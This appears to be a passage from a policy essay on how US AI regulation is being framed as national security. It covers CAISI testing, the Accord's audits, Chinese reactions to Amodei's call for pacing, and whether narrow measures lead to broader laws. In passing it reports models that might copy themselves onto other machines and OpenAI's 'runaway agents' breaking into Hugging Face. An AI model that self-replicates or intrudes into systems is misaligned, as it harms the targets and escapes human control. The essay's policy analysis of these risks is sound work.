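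The older methods are also limited because they require a failure rate, which nobody can calculate for a model that might copy itself onto other machines or help someone make a poison. Testing what the model can do may be the best method available for those dangers. This criticism is therefore stronger against the Pentagon's use of AI than against CAISI's tests for hacking.

A better security argument might even raise standards. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether dropping safety rules achieves it. It would do so only if the resulting lead lasted, the rules really slowed companies down, and moving faster made the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in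 thirteen months. Percentage gaps can mislead, but even an eight-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to rebuild a regulator.

### What gets left out

Suppose a company's hiring software rejects qualified applicants because they are over 50. The applicants have a serious complaint, but no foreign spy can exploit the software's bias, so a security agency has no reason to test for it. Job losses are even harder to present as a security problem. If AI replaces a million office workers and output rises, someone who cares only about national power might count that as a success.

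American AI policy used to address a wider range of concerns. Guo and Zhang measured which words appear near each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's 2023 order. Education, employment, finance, justice and health were the most influential terms in the network of words from the American texts. In June 2025, Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Guo and Zhang did not compare Biden's documents with Trump's, so their results show only where American policy started.

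Loss of control also dropped out, but it partly returned with the Accord. Officials could add it easily because OpenAI's runaway agents did what hackers do. Officials may be slower to notice a loss of control that doesn't resemble an attack, for example if companies and agencies hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

The best reply is that other parts of government can deal with harms unrelated to national security. A federal test of AI models' hacking abilities doesn't prevent a court from hearing an age-discrimination case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The commission could do so without a new argument about China.

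This reply works only while the other laws exist. OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen CAISI and bar states from passing their own AI laws. If Congress accepted that exchange, security would displace the other concerns, because the country would get better tests for hacking but states could no longer write new rules for hiring software.

### Secrecy and punishment

Khlaaf and West point out that when the military uses AI, companies hide how they built the model and the armed forces classify how they use it. The classified benchmark in the June order on frontier models extends some of that secrecy to commercial products.

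The government can use the same powers to restrain a company or to punish it. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three months after the Pentagon had excluded the company, outsiders could only infer the motive from dates and test scores. Emergency powers are fast partly because officials can skip steps such as holding a hearing or publishing their reasons, which would help outsiders tell caution from revenge.

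Any regulator can abuse its power. If a restaurant inspector closes a kitchen out of spite, the owner can read the hygiene rules, see which one the inspector cited, and appeal. AI regulation needs a similar procedure, and a security argument can support one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a law that would give a government agency oversight of security threats from AI systems after their public release. Each part of the proposal copies existing rules for nuclear power, aviation or dangerous biological research, fields that also have secrets to protect.

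Some secrecy would still be necessary, since publishing a question that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would help attackers. The government could keep the questions secret but publish how many models it tested and how many reached the threshold. But officials have little incentive to wait for a new law, which could take years, when Lutnick's letter took effect the evening it arrived.

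### How Beijing read the call for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei had to convince Washington that slowing AI development would not hand the lead to China. He therefore proposed combining a slowdown with tighter controls on chips and distillation, and Chinese officials read the essay too.

The FBI and two other US agencies had recently accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 13 September, the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Its editorial said the essay's real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily read the essay similarly, according to Morales's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call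 to put brakes on AI development* (2026).

The Chinese government was only slightly more diplomatic. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the commerce ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony".

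Researchers quoted by the Global Times gave more detailed reasons. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, noted that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips in the meantime. Liu Shaoshan, who directs AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, gave a good short description of securitization when he said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

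Others saw no real disagreement between Amodei and the White House. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the industry analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no American company will slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. Xin also thought America's focus on containing China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside.

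State media are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. They would probably have attacked chip controls whatever reason Amodei gave for them, and China benefits if Americans believe the controls will prevent a deal. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same difficulty, telling reporters that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like when the United States is also restricting China's computing power.

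Suspicion of this kind makes a deal harder to reach, even one that would benefit both countries. Suppose slowing down would cost China $100 billion a year, and an end to the chip controls would be worth $200 billion a year. The exchange is worthwhile to China only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that Washington will lift the controls. The promise that pacing will keep the US ahead of China makes pacing acceptable in Washington, but every speech that repeats it gives Beijing a reason to lower its estimate of that chance.

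Washington could reduce the suspicion by stating in advance which controls it would lift in return for which verified limits on Chinese AI. China hawks, who mostly want permanent controls, would probably oppose this.

The two governments may also mean different things by "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Guo and Zhang found that the word most closely associated with it in Chinese policy texts was "stability", while the word most closely associated with "safety" in American texts was "robustness". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security published a list of six AI risks that included threats to the country's political regime. A chatbot that spread criticism of the Communist Party might count as an AI incident in Beijing but as free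 speech in Washington.

Still, the two governments have kept talking despite the hostile language. Less than two weeks after the foreign ministry's complaint, they agreed on the AI incident channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, then said the countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety in November.

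A shared fear of accidents is also a security argument, and it seems to persuade both governments. But neither has to give up any progress to answer a hotline. A deal to slow down would require that, so it would need much more trust. John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, argued in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too.

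### Why a narrow measure may still be worth having

Security measures can reduce risk whatever their supporters' motives. A DNA seller that refuses an order for smallpox DNA prevents the same harm whether the law requiring the refusal was passed out of concern about China, terrorism or AI.

Government testers who study hacking learn how to seal off a test environment and how to bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and they would need the same skills to test for loss of control. An agency that already has trained staff and agreements with companies can add a new test much faster than Congress can create a new agency.

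Governments can also widen a narrow measure after an incident. The Accord began to cover runaway models only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The alternative to a narrow measure is often no measure. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster, which a narrow law would reduce to 8% and a broad law to 4%. The broad law has a 20% chance of passing if Congress doesn't pass the narrow one first.

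| What Congress does about the narrow law | Chance that the broad law passes | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pass it | 20% | 8.8% |
| Passes it and loses interest in the broad law | 0% | 8% |
| Passes it, with no effect on the broad law | 20% | 7.2% |
| Passes it and becomes more willing to pass the broad law | 40% | 6.4% |

On these invented figures, the narrow law is worth passing even if it prevents the broad one, unless the broad law would otherwise have had more than a one-in-three chance of passing. Supporters of broad rules therefore have more reason to worry about narrow substitutes when broad rules have a good chance of passing, for example just after a major accident.

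### Stepping stone or substitute?

The next year or two should provide some evidence on whether narrow measures lead to broader ones or replace them.

| Measure | Evidence that it leads to more | Evidence that it replaces more |
|---|---|---|
| The Accord's audits | Congress makes them compulsory | Leaders cite them as a reason to pass no law |
| CAISI's testing | It adds tests for loss of control and publishes the results | Its new duties come with a ban on state AI laws |
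| DNA screening | Congress extends it to private buyers | AI companies cite it to avoid limits on protein-design tools |
| Emergency restrictions | Congress writes a fair procedure for all developers | Officials keep acting against one company at a time |

If a broad law follows a narrow one, the timing alone will not show that the narrow law helped it pass, because an AI accident could have produced the broad law anyway. Statements by the legislators who cast the deciding votes would be better evidence, particularly if they had opposed broad rules before they saw the narrow ones working.

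The record so far is mixed. DNA screening grew from voluntary federal guidance into a rule with penalties, but that took sixteen years. Chip controls have also grown for years but have not led to any limit on what American companies may train.

The Accord's audits may be the most likely to become a substitute for a law. Karpf argues that outside monitoring fails without government enforcement, and compares the evaluators in Amodei's plan to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He notes that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. The Accord's auditors will depend even more on the companies that hire them. In mid-September, two weeks before AI companies signed the Accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson was saying that they could regulate themselves. Opponents of a law can now cite the Accord as proof that he was right.
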